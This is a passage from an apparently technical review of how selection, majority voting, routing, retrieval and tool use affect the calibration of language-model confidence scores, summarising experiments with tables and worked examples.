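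Candidate answers usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers this case for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. If r is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, and σ is now the standard deviation of the scores, the winner's score is too high by an average of

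(1 − r) × σ × mₙ.

With eight candidates, a standard deviation of 10 points and r = 0.5, the winner scores about 14 points above the average candidate, and 7 of those points are noise.

The same bias can affect a single candidate if a system accepts it only when it scores well. Suppose a change to a system lowers its accuracy by one point, and the measurement of that effect has a standard deviation of one point. If a developer keeps the change only when it appears to help, the measured effect in those cases is on average 1.53 points too high.

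Estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. They are unbiased if options really worth 80 receive an average estimate of 80, and calibrated if options *estimated* at 80 are worth 80 on average. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the typical value of such options. Someone who knew that options like the three above are always worth zero would adjust all three estimates to zero and not be disappointed.

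A calibrated verifier's scores already include this adjustment, in effect. If the verifier scored answers to eight unrelated questions and a system returned the highest-scoring one, a returned answer with a score of 80% would still be right 80% of the time, because the other scores carry no information about whether it is right. In best-of-n sampling, however, the candidates all answer the same question, so the other candidates do carry information about whether the returned one is right.

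### Why the mix of questions changes

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and the verifier gives only two scores, "high" and "low". A candidate answer has an 80% chance of scoring high on an easy question and a 20% chance on a hard one. High-scoring answers are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on hard ones. With one candidate per question, four fifths of the high-scoring answers come from easy questions, so a high-scoring answer is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82% of the time. The verifier is calibrated if it reports 82% for a high score.

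Now the system generates eight candidates and returns a high-scoring one if there is one. Nearly every easy question produces at least one high scorer. So do 83% of the hard questions, because each of the eight attempts has a 20% chance of scoring high (1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83). Hard questions now account for 45% of the high scorers returned, up from 20%, and the accuracy of these answers falls to about 65%, while the verifier still gives them an 82% chance of being correct.

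| Candidates | Easy questions with a high scorer | Hard questions with a high scorer | Accuracy of returned high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 77% |
| 4 | over 99% | 59% | 71% |
| 8 | over 99% | 83% | 65% |
| 32 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

The system still gives better answers with eight candidates than with one. If low-scoring candidates are right 75% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, overall accuracy rises from 52.5% to 61%. But average confidence rises from 52.5% to 77%, so a previously calibrated system becomes overconfident by 16 points.

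Zhuang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They describe each question by its easiness, θ, and treat the candidates for a question as independent of each other once θ is known. They then make two assumptions, both of which hold in the example:

- At any given score, answers to easier questions are right at least as often as answers to harder ones.
- Easier questions tend to produce higher scores. More exactly, for every score s, the probability that a candidate scores s or lower never rises with easiness.

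Under these assumptions, the accuracy of answers returned with a given score cannot rise as n grows. So if the verifier is calibrated on single answers, its scores for selected answers are either correct or too high.

The proof tracks how much each kind of question contributes to the answers that the system returns with score s. With n candidates, the contribution of questions with easiness θ is proportional to

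h(θ) × f(s | θ) × F(s | θ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Here h(θ) is the share of questions with easiness θ, and f(s | θ) measures how often their candidates score s. F(s | θ) is the probability that a candidate scores no higher than s, so the last factor is the probability that none of the other n − 1 candidates scores higher. Each additional candidate multiplies the contribution by another F(s | θ). This factor is smaller for easy questions, where another candidate is more likely to score above s, so hard questions make up a growing share of the selected answers with score s. Answers with that score are right no more often on hard questions than on easy ones, so the overall accuracy of the selected answers with score s falls or stays the same.

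Calibration stays the same if answers with the same score are equally likely to be right on every kind of question. If high-scoring answers in the example were right 82% of the time on both easy and hard questions, changing the mix of questions would not affect calibration.

The assumptions can also fail. On some questions, the model often gives a wrong answer that the verifier also scores highly. With more candidates, the selected answers to these questions would more often have very high scores and less often moderate ones, so accuracy at moderate scores could rise. The proposition therefore doesn't establish what happens with real verifiers.

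### Tests with real verifiers

Zhuang and colleagues tested nine verifiers, mostly on school mathematics and other arithmetic. Single answers that their own 9-billion-parameter model scored between 80% and 90% were right 92% of the time, so the model was somewhat underconfident. When the system returned the best of 32 candidates, answers in the same range were right only 78% of the time, so the model was now overconfident even though its scores had not changed.

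The researchers then calibrated the verifiers on single answers and repeated the test with many combinations of answering model and verifier. With 16 candidates, 111 of 113 combinations were overconfident about the answers they selected. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. On datasets the researchers had not used for calibration, the gap ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points for pools of 2 to 32 candidates.

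Zhuang and colleagues also looked directly at the effect of question difficulty, which they estimated roughly from the average score of the other candidate answers. Among answers that the 9-billion-parameter verifier scored between 80% and 90%, accuracy was 75.6% in the hardest third by this measure, 93.4% in the middle third and 98.3% in the easiest. This fits the assumption that an answer with the same score is less likely to be correct on a hard question, though they note that it doesn't prove it.

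The paper proposes to remedy the effect by calibrating on selected answers instead of single ones. Employees of StartLux, which makes three of the nine verifiers, co-wrote the paper, but the results are consistent across verifiers from several developers, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to StartLux's models. However, nearly all of the paper's evidence on best-of-n calibration comes from problems with short, checkable answers.

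In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) independently studied whether an error guarantee still holds when a system returns the best of several answers. Instead of showing a confidence, a system can accept only the answers that score above a threshold and pass the rest to a person. A statistical procedure sets the threshold on labelled examples so that, with at least 90% probability, the share of wrong answers among those accepted stays below a target. Zhuang and colleagues had found that when a system returned the best of 16 answers, thresholds set on single answers missed a 5% target in 44 of 67 combinations.

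Balaji sampled 32 solutions per problem from two small open models on GSM8K. Two signals served as the main verifiers: statistics of the solution's token probabilities, and a probe that reads the network's internal activations. Balaji set each threshold on unselected solutions to half of the problems, applied it to the selected solutions for the other half, and repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the problems. The targets were error rates of about 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. A ratio above 1 in this table means that accepted answers were wrong more often than the target allows:

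| Model and signal | Divisions in which the procedure set a threshold | Error ÷ target, one solution | Error ÷ target, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 9% | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 3% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In three of the four cases, selection raised the error rate above the target. For the probe on Qwen3-4B, about 15% of accepted answers were wrong, against a target of 10%.

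The first column of figures shows a weakness in the guarantee. When the procedure finds no safe threshold, it accepts no answers, which counts as meeting the guarantee. A procedure that sets a threshold only 5% of the time can therefore exceed the target error rate every time it sets one and still fail less than 10% of the time overall. In Balaji's test, the error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of divisions for any signal and pool size. An operator who checked only this figure would see no problem, even though the error rate among the answers users received was above the target.

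Setting the threshold on selected solutions makes the guarantee valid again. But with 32 candidates, the corrected procedure accepted an average of 0.5% of answers or fewer in three of the four cases. This is partly because there were few labelled problems, 74 for one model and 122 for the other. For a 10% target, Balaji's standard procedure needs at least 51 labelled answers above the threshold if all of them are correct, and more if any are wrong. The exception was again the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, which picked solutions well enough to lower the model's error rate to 12%, below the target. In that case, the share of accepted answers rose from 9% to 22%.

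Selection didn't even reliably improve the answers. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the selected solution peaked with two candidates and was 3.3 points lower with 32. With the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose by 7.7 points. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that a weak verifier overrates. The experiment covers only two small models and one set of problems, and the error ratios come from the few divisions in which the procedure set a threshold, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

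### Using the other candidates' scores

If a score misleads because it ignores the competition, a verifier that takes the competition into account should do better. In the example with easy and hard questions, the number of high scorers among the eight candidates nearly reveals which kind of question it is:

| High scorers among eight | Probability that the question is easy | Accuracy of a high scorer |
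|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 34% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 94% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 95% |

A system that reported these figures instead of a constant 82% would be calibrated, and its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trained a verifier that reads all the candidates together. Its confidence in the answers it selected was better calibrated than that of verifiers that score each candidate alone. It also selected better answers, with an accuracy of 58.7% when choosing among 64 candidates on problems from AMC12, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 55.2% for the best of the other verifiers. This is compatible with the overconfidence that Zhuang and colleagues found, because the proposition applies to a score computed from one candidate at a time. Selection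 harms calibration when the confidence leaves out information about the question from the other candidates.

### Majority votes and fresh samples

Many systems use no verifier. They sample several answers, return the most common one, and report the share of samples that gave that answer as the confidence. This share is subject to the optimizer's curse because the systems use the same samples to choose the answer and to score it.

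Suppose a model gives each of two answers half of the time. In ten samples, the answers tie only a quarter of the time, and otherwise one is ahead by chance. The leading answer's share averages 62%, although each answer's probability is 50%. With 50 samples, the leading share averages 56%.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, analyse this bias. If π̂(k) is the share of samples that give answer k and π(k) is the model's true probability of giving it, then

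E[max π̂(k)] ≥ max π(k).

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. The remedy is to choose the answer with one set of samples and measure its share in another. In the example above, whichever answer wins the first vote has an average share of 50% in the fresh samples, which is correct.

Fresh samples are also biased as an estimate of the probability of the model's *most likely* answer. They give too low a figure on average, because the first vote sometimes picks a less likely answer by chance and the fresh samples then measure that answer's share. The lower figure is the appropriate one for a user who sees the chosen answer. Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows, and they nearly disappear on questions where one answer is far ahead.

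Wang and colleagues tested both methods on five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three sets of open-ended questions, with 50 samples per question. Fresh samples gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, and the remaining ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. With 50 samples, most of the miscalibration came from models repeating wrong answers, and no way of splitting the samples can correct that. The bias matters more for systems that draw only five or ten samples, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples.

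Some of the improvement may also be an artifact of the ECE, because these models were overconfident and anything that lowers their confidence tends to lower the ECE. Wang and colleagues show that when the top answer has a moderate lead over the second, fresh samples can give the lower ECE but an estimate further from the value that unlimited samples would give.

Fresh samples aren't always worth using. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for the same bias in business experiments, where a company tests several versions of a product and adopts the one that performs best. Using separate data to choose and to evaluate removed the most bias when the versions were about equally good. When they differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate did best. It was also best for picking the right version, because it uses all of the data to choose. A system with a fixed number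 of samples faces the same trade-off, because samples set aside to measure confidence can't help to choose the answer.

### Routing uncertain questions

Scaffolds can select questions as well as answers. The AutoThink models reason only when their confidence in their immediate answer is below 90%. In a *cascade*, a smaller model answers first and passes the questions it is uncertain about to a larger one. In both cases, the final answers are to questions that the system selected based on its confidence in the first answer.

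Having a model reason only when its immediate answer is uncertain can harm calibration in the same way as sending it only hard questions. Suppose that when the model is 90% confident after reasoning, it is right 95% of the time if its immediate answer was confident and 80% of the time if its immediate answer was uncertain. If it reasons about every question, and two thirds of these 90% confidence answers follow a confident immediate answer, then 90% of them are right and the model is calibrated at that level. If it reasons only when uncertain, 80% of them are right.

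Zhuang and colleagues prove the general rule. Take all cases with the same confidence after reasoning. If accuracy among them never falls as the *first* confidence rises, then

accuracy when the first confidence was low ≤ accuracy overall ≤ accuracy when it was high.

A model may be calibrated when it reasons about every question but miscalibrated on the questions that a gate sends to reasoning. If accuracy never falls as the first confidence rises, the model is overconfident, or at best calibrated, on those questions. If accuracy never rises with the first confidence, the model is underconfident or calibrated on them. It stays calibrated exactly when the gate's decision adds no information about correctness beyond the final confidence.

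In tests, 11 of 12 models were less accurate on the questions sent to reasoning than on other questions with the same reported confidence. When between 10% and 50% of questions were sent to reasoning, overconfidence on those questions reached 16 points on one set of decisions. Seven pairs of models were tested in cascades, where the smaller model passed 30% of questions to the larger one. These pairs were overconfident by 2.3 to 8.4 points on the larger model's answers.

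The direction of the error depends on the task. A model may be unsure about a long calculation only because it can't do it at once, and reasoning then solves the problem reliably. In such cases, reasoning helps most on the questions where the model's first confidence was low. Zhuang and colleagues also analysed public records from System Switch, a system from another developer in which one model defers uncertain decisions to a reasoning model. Across 21 settings, the reasoning model's calibration on the deferred decisions ranged from 10.7 points of underconfidence to 18.1 points of overconfidence. A developer therefore can't correct for routing by lowering every confidence by a fixed amount.

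An acceptable overall error rate can hide a high error rate among reasoned answers. If 90% of accepted answers come directly from the model with an error rate of 3%, and 10% come from reasoning with an error rate of 23%, the overall error rate is 5%. In a test on difficult decisions in Chinese, a tenth of the questions were sent to reasoning, and a threshold set without regard to routing was meant to limit errors to 5%. Of the reasoned answers accepted, 27.9% were wrong.

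### Letting the most confident agent speak

Some systems have several AI agents discuss a problem and let the most confident one speak next. This rule can favour agents that overrate their chances of being right. Suppose ten agents are equally likely to be right. Nine overrate or underrate their chances at random, and the tenth judges its chances perfectly. As *Decision System Engineering* shows for bidders in an auction, the tenth wins only if the other nine all underrate their chances, which happens about once in 500 times.

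In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited a system of this kind. In each round, every agent privately gave an answer and a confidence, and the most confident agent then wrote a message to the group. The main test used three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Across 23,391 private answers, average stated confidence was 0.790 and accuracy was 0.518.

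That gap covers all the answers, not just those of the agents chosen to speak, so it measures how overconfident the agents were before any selection. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 on held-out problems. Jiang and colleagues did not rerun the system with the corrected confidences.

They measured the effect of selection separately, by comparing the most confident agent's answer with a random choice among the agents' answers. They also repeated the audit with Google's Gemma-4-31B and with multiple-choice questions in biology:

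| | gpt-oss, mathematics | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 79.0% | 72.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 51.8% | 59.3% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Most confident agent is right | 49.7% | 53.2% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| Randomly chosen answer is right | 49.0% | 56.9% | 47.4% | 45.5% |

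In the main test, choosing the most confident agent was barely better than choosing at random. There was little to gain because the three copies usually agreed, and only about a tenth of the rounds contained both right and wrong answers. With Gemma, choosing the most confident agent was less accurate than choosing at random, by 11.2 percentage points in mathematics and 5.6 in biology. Part of this difference may come from responses without a usable answer, which the random choice excluded.

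On the biology questions, gpt-oss's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64, yet choosing answers by it was 3.7 points worse than choosing at random. A respectable AUROC isn't enough because AUROC compares answers across all questions, so confidence scores well even if it is merely higher on easy questions. Choosing between agents requires confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones on the *same* question.

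Even if a developer calibrates the private confidence in this system perfectly, the chosen agent may give the group a different answer from the one that confidence applies to. In the main test, the agent's public answer differed from its private one 20.4% of the time, and in most of those cases the new answer had not appeared earlier in the discussion. These changes lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in the main test and raised it by 0.9 to 12.2 points in the other three.

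## What do retrieved documents, search and code execution do to confidence?

Choosing among a model's answers can't supply facts that the model lacks, so many systems consult outside sources. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program called a *retriever* finds passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The appliance company's help service works this way. An agent instead decides when to search or run a program, and uses the result to decide what to do next.

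A model's confidence in an answer it copies from a retrieved passage should match how often such answers are right. Suppose that for every 100 questions, the retriever returns a passage with the right answer for 60, a passage with a wrong answer for 20, and nothing useful for the other 20. If the model copies whatever answer it finds, 60 of its 80 copied answers are right, so it should be 75% confident in them. If the documents then go out of date and the split becomes 40 right and 40 wrong, the calibrated confidence falls to 50%. Each passage still looks as authoritative as before, so the model can only rely on signs of trouble, such as passages that contradict each other or don't address the question.

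### Passages supplied before the answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how open models of about 7 billion parameters respond to different mixes of passages. The questions were simple factual ones, in English for Llama and in Chinese for Qwen. Helpful passages contained the evidence for the right answer. Unhelpful ones resembled the question in topic and wording but didn't answer it. The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including agreement among 16 sampled answers and a number that the model stated with its answer. The Brier scores were:

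| Passages in the prompt | Sampled agreement, English | Stated confidence, English | Sampled agreement, Chinese | Stated confidence, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 helpful, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 5 helpful, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 1 helpful, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

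One helpful passage greatly improved the score for sampled agreement, even among nine unhelpful ones, and adding ten more unhelpful passages made almost no difference. The models could evidently find the helpful passage and ignore the rest. Higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement, because the uncertainty term of the Brier score shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. With one helpful passage in ten, Qwen2.5-7B was right 86% of the time. A constant confidence of 86% would score 0.118, but the model's own confidence scored better, at 0.079.

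When all ten passages were unhelpful, the score for sampled agreement got worse, though only slightly in Chinese, while the score for Llama's stated confidence seemed to improve from 0.445 to 0.139. However, these scores leave out the questions a model refused to answer, and unhelpful passages made refusals much more common, so the rows of the table cover different questions. Qwen2.5-7B refused 3% of questions without passages and 36% with ten unhelpful ones, including more than a third of those it should have been able to answer from memory. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 41% to 17%. With refusals included, its Brier score rose from 0.245 to 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always stating 50%.

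Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that unhelpful passages made the models strongly overconfident. Accuracy fell, while confidence spread over a wider range rather than rising uniformly. On questions that a model reliably answered from memory, it was slightly underconfident without passages but became overconfident when given only unhelpful ones, because its accuracy dropped so far.

The change in a model's uncertainty when it receives passages can help decide when it should refuse to answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built a procedure that runs the model with and without the passages. It first checks how uncertain the model is without them and how much they change its uncertainty, then considers refusing only if the model doesn't seem to know the answer. With ten unhelpful passages, a single confidence threshold made the unmodified model refuse 77% of the questions it should have answered.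 The two-stage procedure cut this to 28% and raised the share of responses that were either correct answers or justified refusals from 44% to 52%. These results come from an idealised setting, and the procedure requires an extra run of the model.

### How noise affects stated confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied stated confidence in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When ordinary retrievers supplied three Wikipedia passages per question, each model's average ECE over four sets of questions was between 0.41 and 0.58. This is poor calibration, but the figures don't measure how much of the error came from retrieval.

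A controlled experiment isolates the effect better. The researchers gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, plus two passages written by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the condition, both added passages supported a wrong answer, covered a related topic without answering the question, or were irrelevant.

False passages raised ECE the most. The models' average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, even though the evidence was now contradictory. Related and irrelevant passages raised ECE less, but they increased average confidence, as if more text meant more support. Irrelevant passages also lowered AUROC almost as much as false ones did, so confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

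This may be consistent with the finding that models can pick one helpful passage out of twenty, because the studies made different comparisons. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared mixed passages with no passages, while Liu and colleagues compared them with the correct passage alone. A model may do much better with one good passage and nine bad ones than with nothing, but worse than with the good one alone. The clearest results also concern different signals, agreement among sampled answers in one case and stated confidence in the other.

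Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond to noise. Let f(q, P) stand for the answer and confidence that a model gives to question q with passages P:

- If the passages contradict each other, f(q, P) ≈ f(q, no passages).
- If some passages are irrelevant, f(q, P) ≈ f(q, P without the irrelevant ones).
- If no passage is helpful, f(q, P) ≈ f(q, no passages).

The rule about contradictions is the most questionable. If an old manual and a new one list different part numbers, the help service should check their dates. Answering from memory would discard the right number along with the wrong one, and the model may never have learned the right one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may lower confidence without correcting the answer.

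To train models on the rules, they assembled groups of three passages for questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts. The model wrote several responses to each question. In each, it judged every passage, judged whether the group pointed to one answer, and then gave its own answer and confidence. The researchers kept responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and chose those whose confidence best matched the outcome. They then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own filtered responses. Averaged over the four models and four sets of questions, the results were:

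| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 |
| Rules added to the prompt | 0.350 |
| Training on answers and confidences, without the judgments | 0.406 |
| NOVA training | 0.296 |

Training lowered ECE by about 11 percentage points, and the prompt alone produced half of that gain. Training on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning did not improve ECE on average, which suggests that the models benefited from learning to assess passages and not just from seeing lower confidences. With five passages instead of three, NOVA training lowered ECE by 8 points on two of the question sets. With passages from a real retriever, it lowered ECE from 0.49 to 0.30, which is still far too high for users to take the stated confidence literally.

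### Does code execution affect confidence differently from search?

An agent that chooses its own searches also decides when to stop searching. Search can improve accuracy far more than reasoning does, as Lacombe and colleagues found with climate statements, but it may also give the agent unwarranted confidence.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether this depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three configurations: without tools, prompted to use a tool, and trained by reinforcement learning to use one. The tool was search for two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter for three sets of mathematics problems.

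Their measure was the average stated confidence in wrong answers. To keep the comparison fair, they included only questions that all three configurations got wrong. In each cell of this table, the figures run from no tool, to prompted use, to trained use:

| Questions and tool | Accuracy (%) | Confidence in shared wrong answers (%) | Estimated overall overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, search | 15.5 → 34.3 → 43.1 | 87.9 → 90.1 → 94.8 | 72 → 56 → 52 |
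| HotpotQA, search | 18.7 → 22.4 → 27.4 | 85.9 → 91.1 → 96.7 | 67 → 69 → 69 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2 → 4.4 → 18.2 | 96.8 → 91.5 → 86.8 | 85 → 87 → 69 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7 → 5.8 → 19.8 | 96.8 → 90.4 → 87.9 | 81 → 85 → 68 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4 → 48.6 → 77.0 | 97.1 → 91.3 → 89.0 | 34 → 43 → 12 |

Xuan and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code execution on every set of questions. The differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. They conclude that search makes agents overconfident and that code execution reduces overconfidence.

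They attribute the difference to the feedback that each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may become more confident simply because it has searched.

Suppose a model's answer has a 50% chance of being right. A search finds a passage that seems to support the answer 95% of the time if it is right and 90% of the time if it is wrong. Finding such a passage should raise the model's confidence only to 51%. Now suppose that running a program produces an error for half of all wrong answers and for no right ones. A run without errors should raise confidence from 50% to 67%, and an error should lower it to zero. A run without errors doesn't prove the answer is right, because a program can run perfectly and solve the wrong equation.

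The explanation is plausible, but as with the earlier results on reasoning effort, confidence in wrong answers doesn't show whether calibration worsened overall. On NQ, the model without search got 845 of every 1,000 questions wrong, and the trained search agent got 569 wrong. The agent was more confident when it was wrong, but the gap between confidence and accuracy over all questions may still have shrunk.

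The table's last column estimates this gap as the confidence in shared wrong answers minus accuracy. This assumes the model was about as confident in its other answers, which seems reasonable because its confidence was high nearly everywhere. For the two trained search agents, the estimates of 52 and 69 points are close to the ECEs of 0.528 and 0.699 that Xuan and colleagues report. The estimate is least reliable on MATH-500, where most answers were right.

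By this estimate, search reduced overall overconfidence on NQ by about 20 points, because accuracy rose much more than confidence. On HotpotQA, where search added less accuracy, overconfidence grew slightly. Code execution seems less beneficial by this estimate than it does from the confidence figures alone. When the prompt merely told the model to use code, the model's accuracy fell more than its confidence, so overconfidence probably increased on all three sets of mathematics problems. Only the agent trained to use code was clearly less overconfident than the model without tools, but it was still less well calibrated on the AIME competition problems than the search agent was on NQ.

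The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because it used search only for factual questions and code execution only for mathematics. The model started at 97% confidence in its wrong mathematical answers, which left almost no room for an increase. Testing both tools on the same questions would help settle this, as would testing larger models. Xuan and colleagues used only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and don't know how the pattern changes with size.

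### Agents that search for hard-to-find facts

OpenAI's BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions with short, easily checked answers that are hard to find on the web. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-ZH*, wrote 289 similar questions in Chinese and tested 24 models and search products on them. They conclude that search increases calibration error, and note that OpenAI observed the same trend on BrowseComp.

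Their evidence is a comparison between DeepSeek-R1 without search and DeepSeek's search product. With search, accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6% and calibration error rose from 59% to 65%. If both systems were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence must also have fallen, from about 82% to 73%, but by less than accuracy did. Accuracy may have fallen because unreliable pages overrode what the model already knew. The product also searched only once per question, which is rarely enough for questions that combine several clues.

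The other results don't show that search generally harms calibration. The 15 models without browsing had an average calibration error of 67%, and the nine search products averaged 49%. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%). These averages compare different models, so they can't show that search helps either. The grading instructions count a missing confidence as 100%, which could inflate the calibration error of products that didn't follow the requested format.

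Keeping the model fixed and changing only the search quality gives cleaner evidence. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and kept 830 of OpenAI's questions, for which people had verified the supporting documents. Each agent used either BM25, a traditional retriever that matches words, or a much stronger neural retriever that compares meanings. The calibration error here is a *root-mean-square* (RMS) error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE, and the two measures aren't directly comparable.

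| Agent | Accuracy, weak → strong retriever | RMS calibration error, weak → strong retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 28.7% → 42.9% | 46.5% → 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 57.4% → 59.8% |

Chen and colleagues compared two retrievers across nine agents. The stronger one made every agent more accurate and improved the calibration of all but o3 and Qwen3-32B. RMS calibration error doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so o3 may have become too confident or, since its accuracy rose by 14 points, too cautious.

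Better evidence doesn't always improve calibration. In the main test, agents saw only the opening of each document. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%. An error that large at this accuracy must mostly reflect overconfidence, so the agent's confidence probably rose about as much as its accuracy.

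Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, made the evidence worse instead of better. They kept the English questions from the same benchmark but translated the supporting documents, so that all the evidence for a question was in one assigned language, which for most questions wasn't English. With the strong retriever, the results were:

| Agent | Accuracy, original → translated | Calibration error, original → translated | Searches per question, original → translated |
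|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% → 42.3% | 11.9% → 19.4% | 28.5 → 34.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6% → 18.0% | 36.2% → 45.9% | 13.9 → 16.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.1% → 15.2% | 42.5% → 57.5% | 25.4 → 30.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.9% → 11.9% | 34.6% → 42.6% | 13.2 → 14.2 |

When the evidence was harder to find or read, all four agents lost more than 20 points of accuracy, and their calibration errors rose by 7 to 15 points. If most of the error is overconfidence, the agents must have become less confident, but not by enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b lost almost the same accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b's calibration error rose twice as much. Agents therefore differ in how well their confidence tracks the quality of the evidence, not only in their average confidence.

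The extra searches didn't recover the lost accuracy. The agent also had difficulty using the documents once it had them. When Lu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b all the supporting documents directly, translation still lowered its accuracy from 94.7% to 85.3%.

The leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, gives one calibration error per entry and does not compare models with and without tools. Scale AI also removed questions whose answers a web search could easily find, so such a comparison would understate what search contributes. In August 2025, RMS calibration errors on the leaderboard ranged from 34% to 89%, and the most accurate entry, at 25.3% accuracy, had an error of 50%. Models have since become far more accurate on the test, and these figures may not describe current ones.

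Scale AI treats high calibration errors on this test as strong evidence that models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues object that a model can have either problem without the other. If a model gives every answer with 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and the highest possible when they are all right.

### Overconfident scores can still rank answers

A search agent's confidence may be far too high and still show which answers to trust. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer BrowseComp questions and state their confidence after many searches. At 90% to 94% confidence, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 53% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b was right no more often. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than twice the overall average.

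The prompt may have encouraged high numbers. It told the agents to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one.

Ou and colleagues used the ranking to decide when an agent should try again. If its confidence in an answer falls below a threshold, the agent starts over, up to ten times in all. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the system returns the most confident answer. They used a separate set of questions to choose the threshold, taking the lowest confidence above which accuracy exceeded the average by a chosen proportion. This threshold works even if answers given with 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

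With this method, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% for a single attempt to 52.1%, with an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached only 47.5%. Accuracy rose to 54.5% when the agent was told which answers it had already given with low confidence and asked for a different one.

As in best-of-n sampling, repeated attempts could improve accuracy but worsen the calibration of the returned answers, because the model has more chances to produce a confident wrong answer on hard questions. Ou and colleagues judge the method by accuracy and the number of attempts, so its effect on calibration remains untested.

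Inflated confidence and useful ranking also occur together outside web search. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found both with three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it. All three methods needed recalibration before anyone could read their scores as probabilities.

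### When does outside evidence help?

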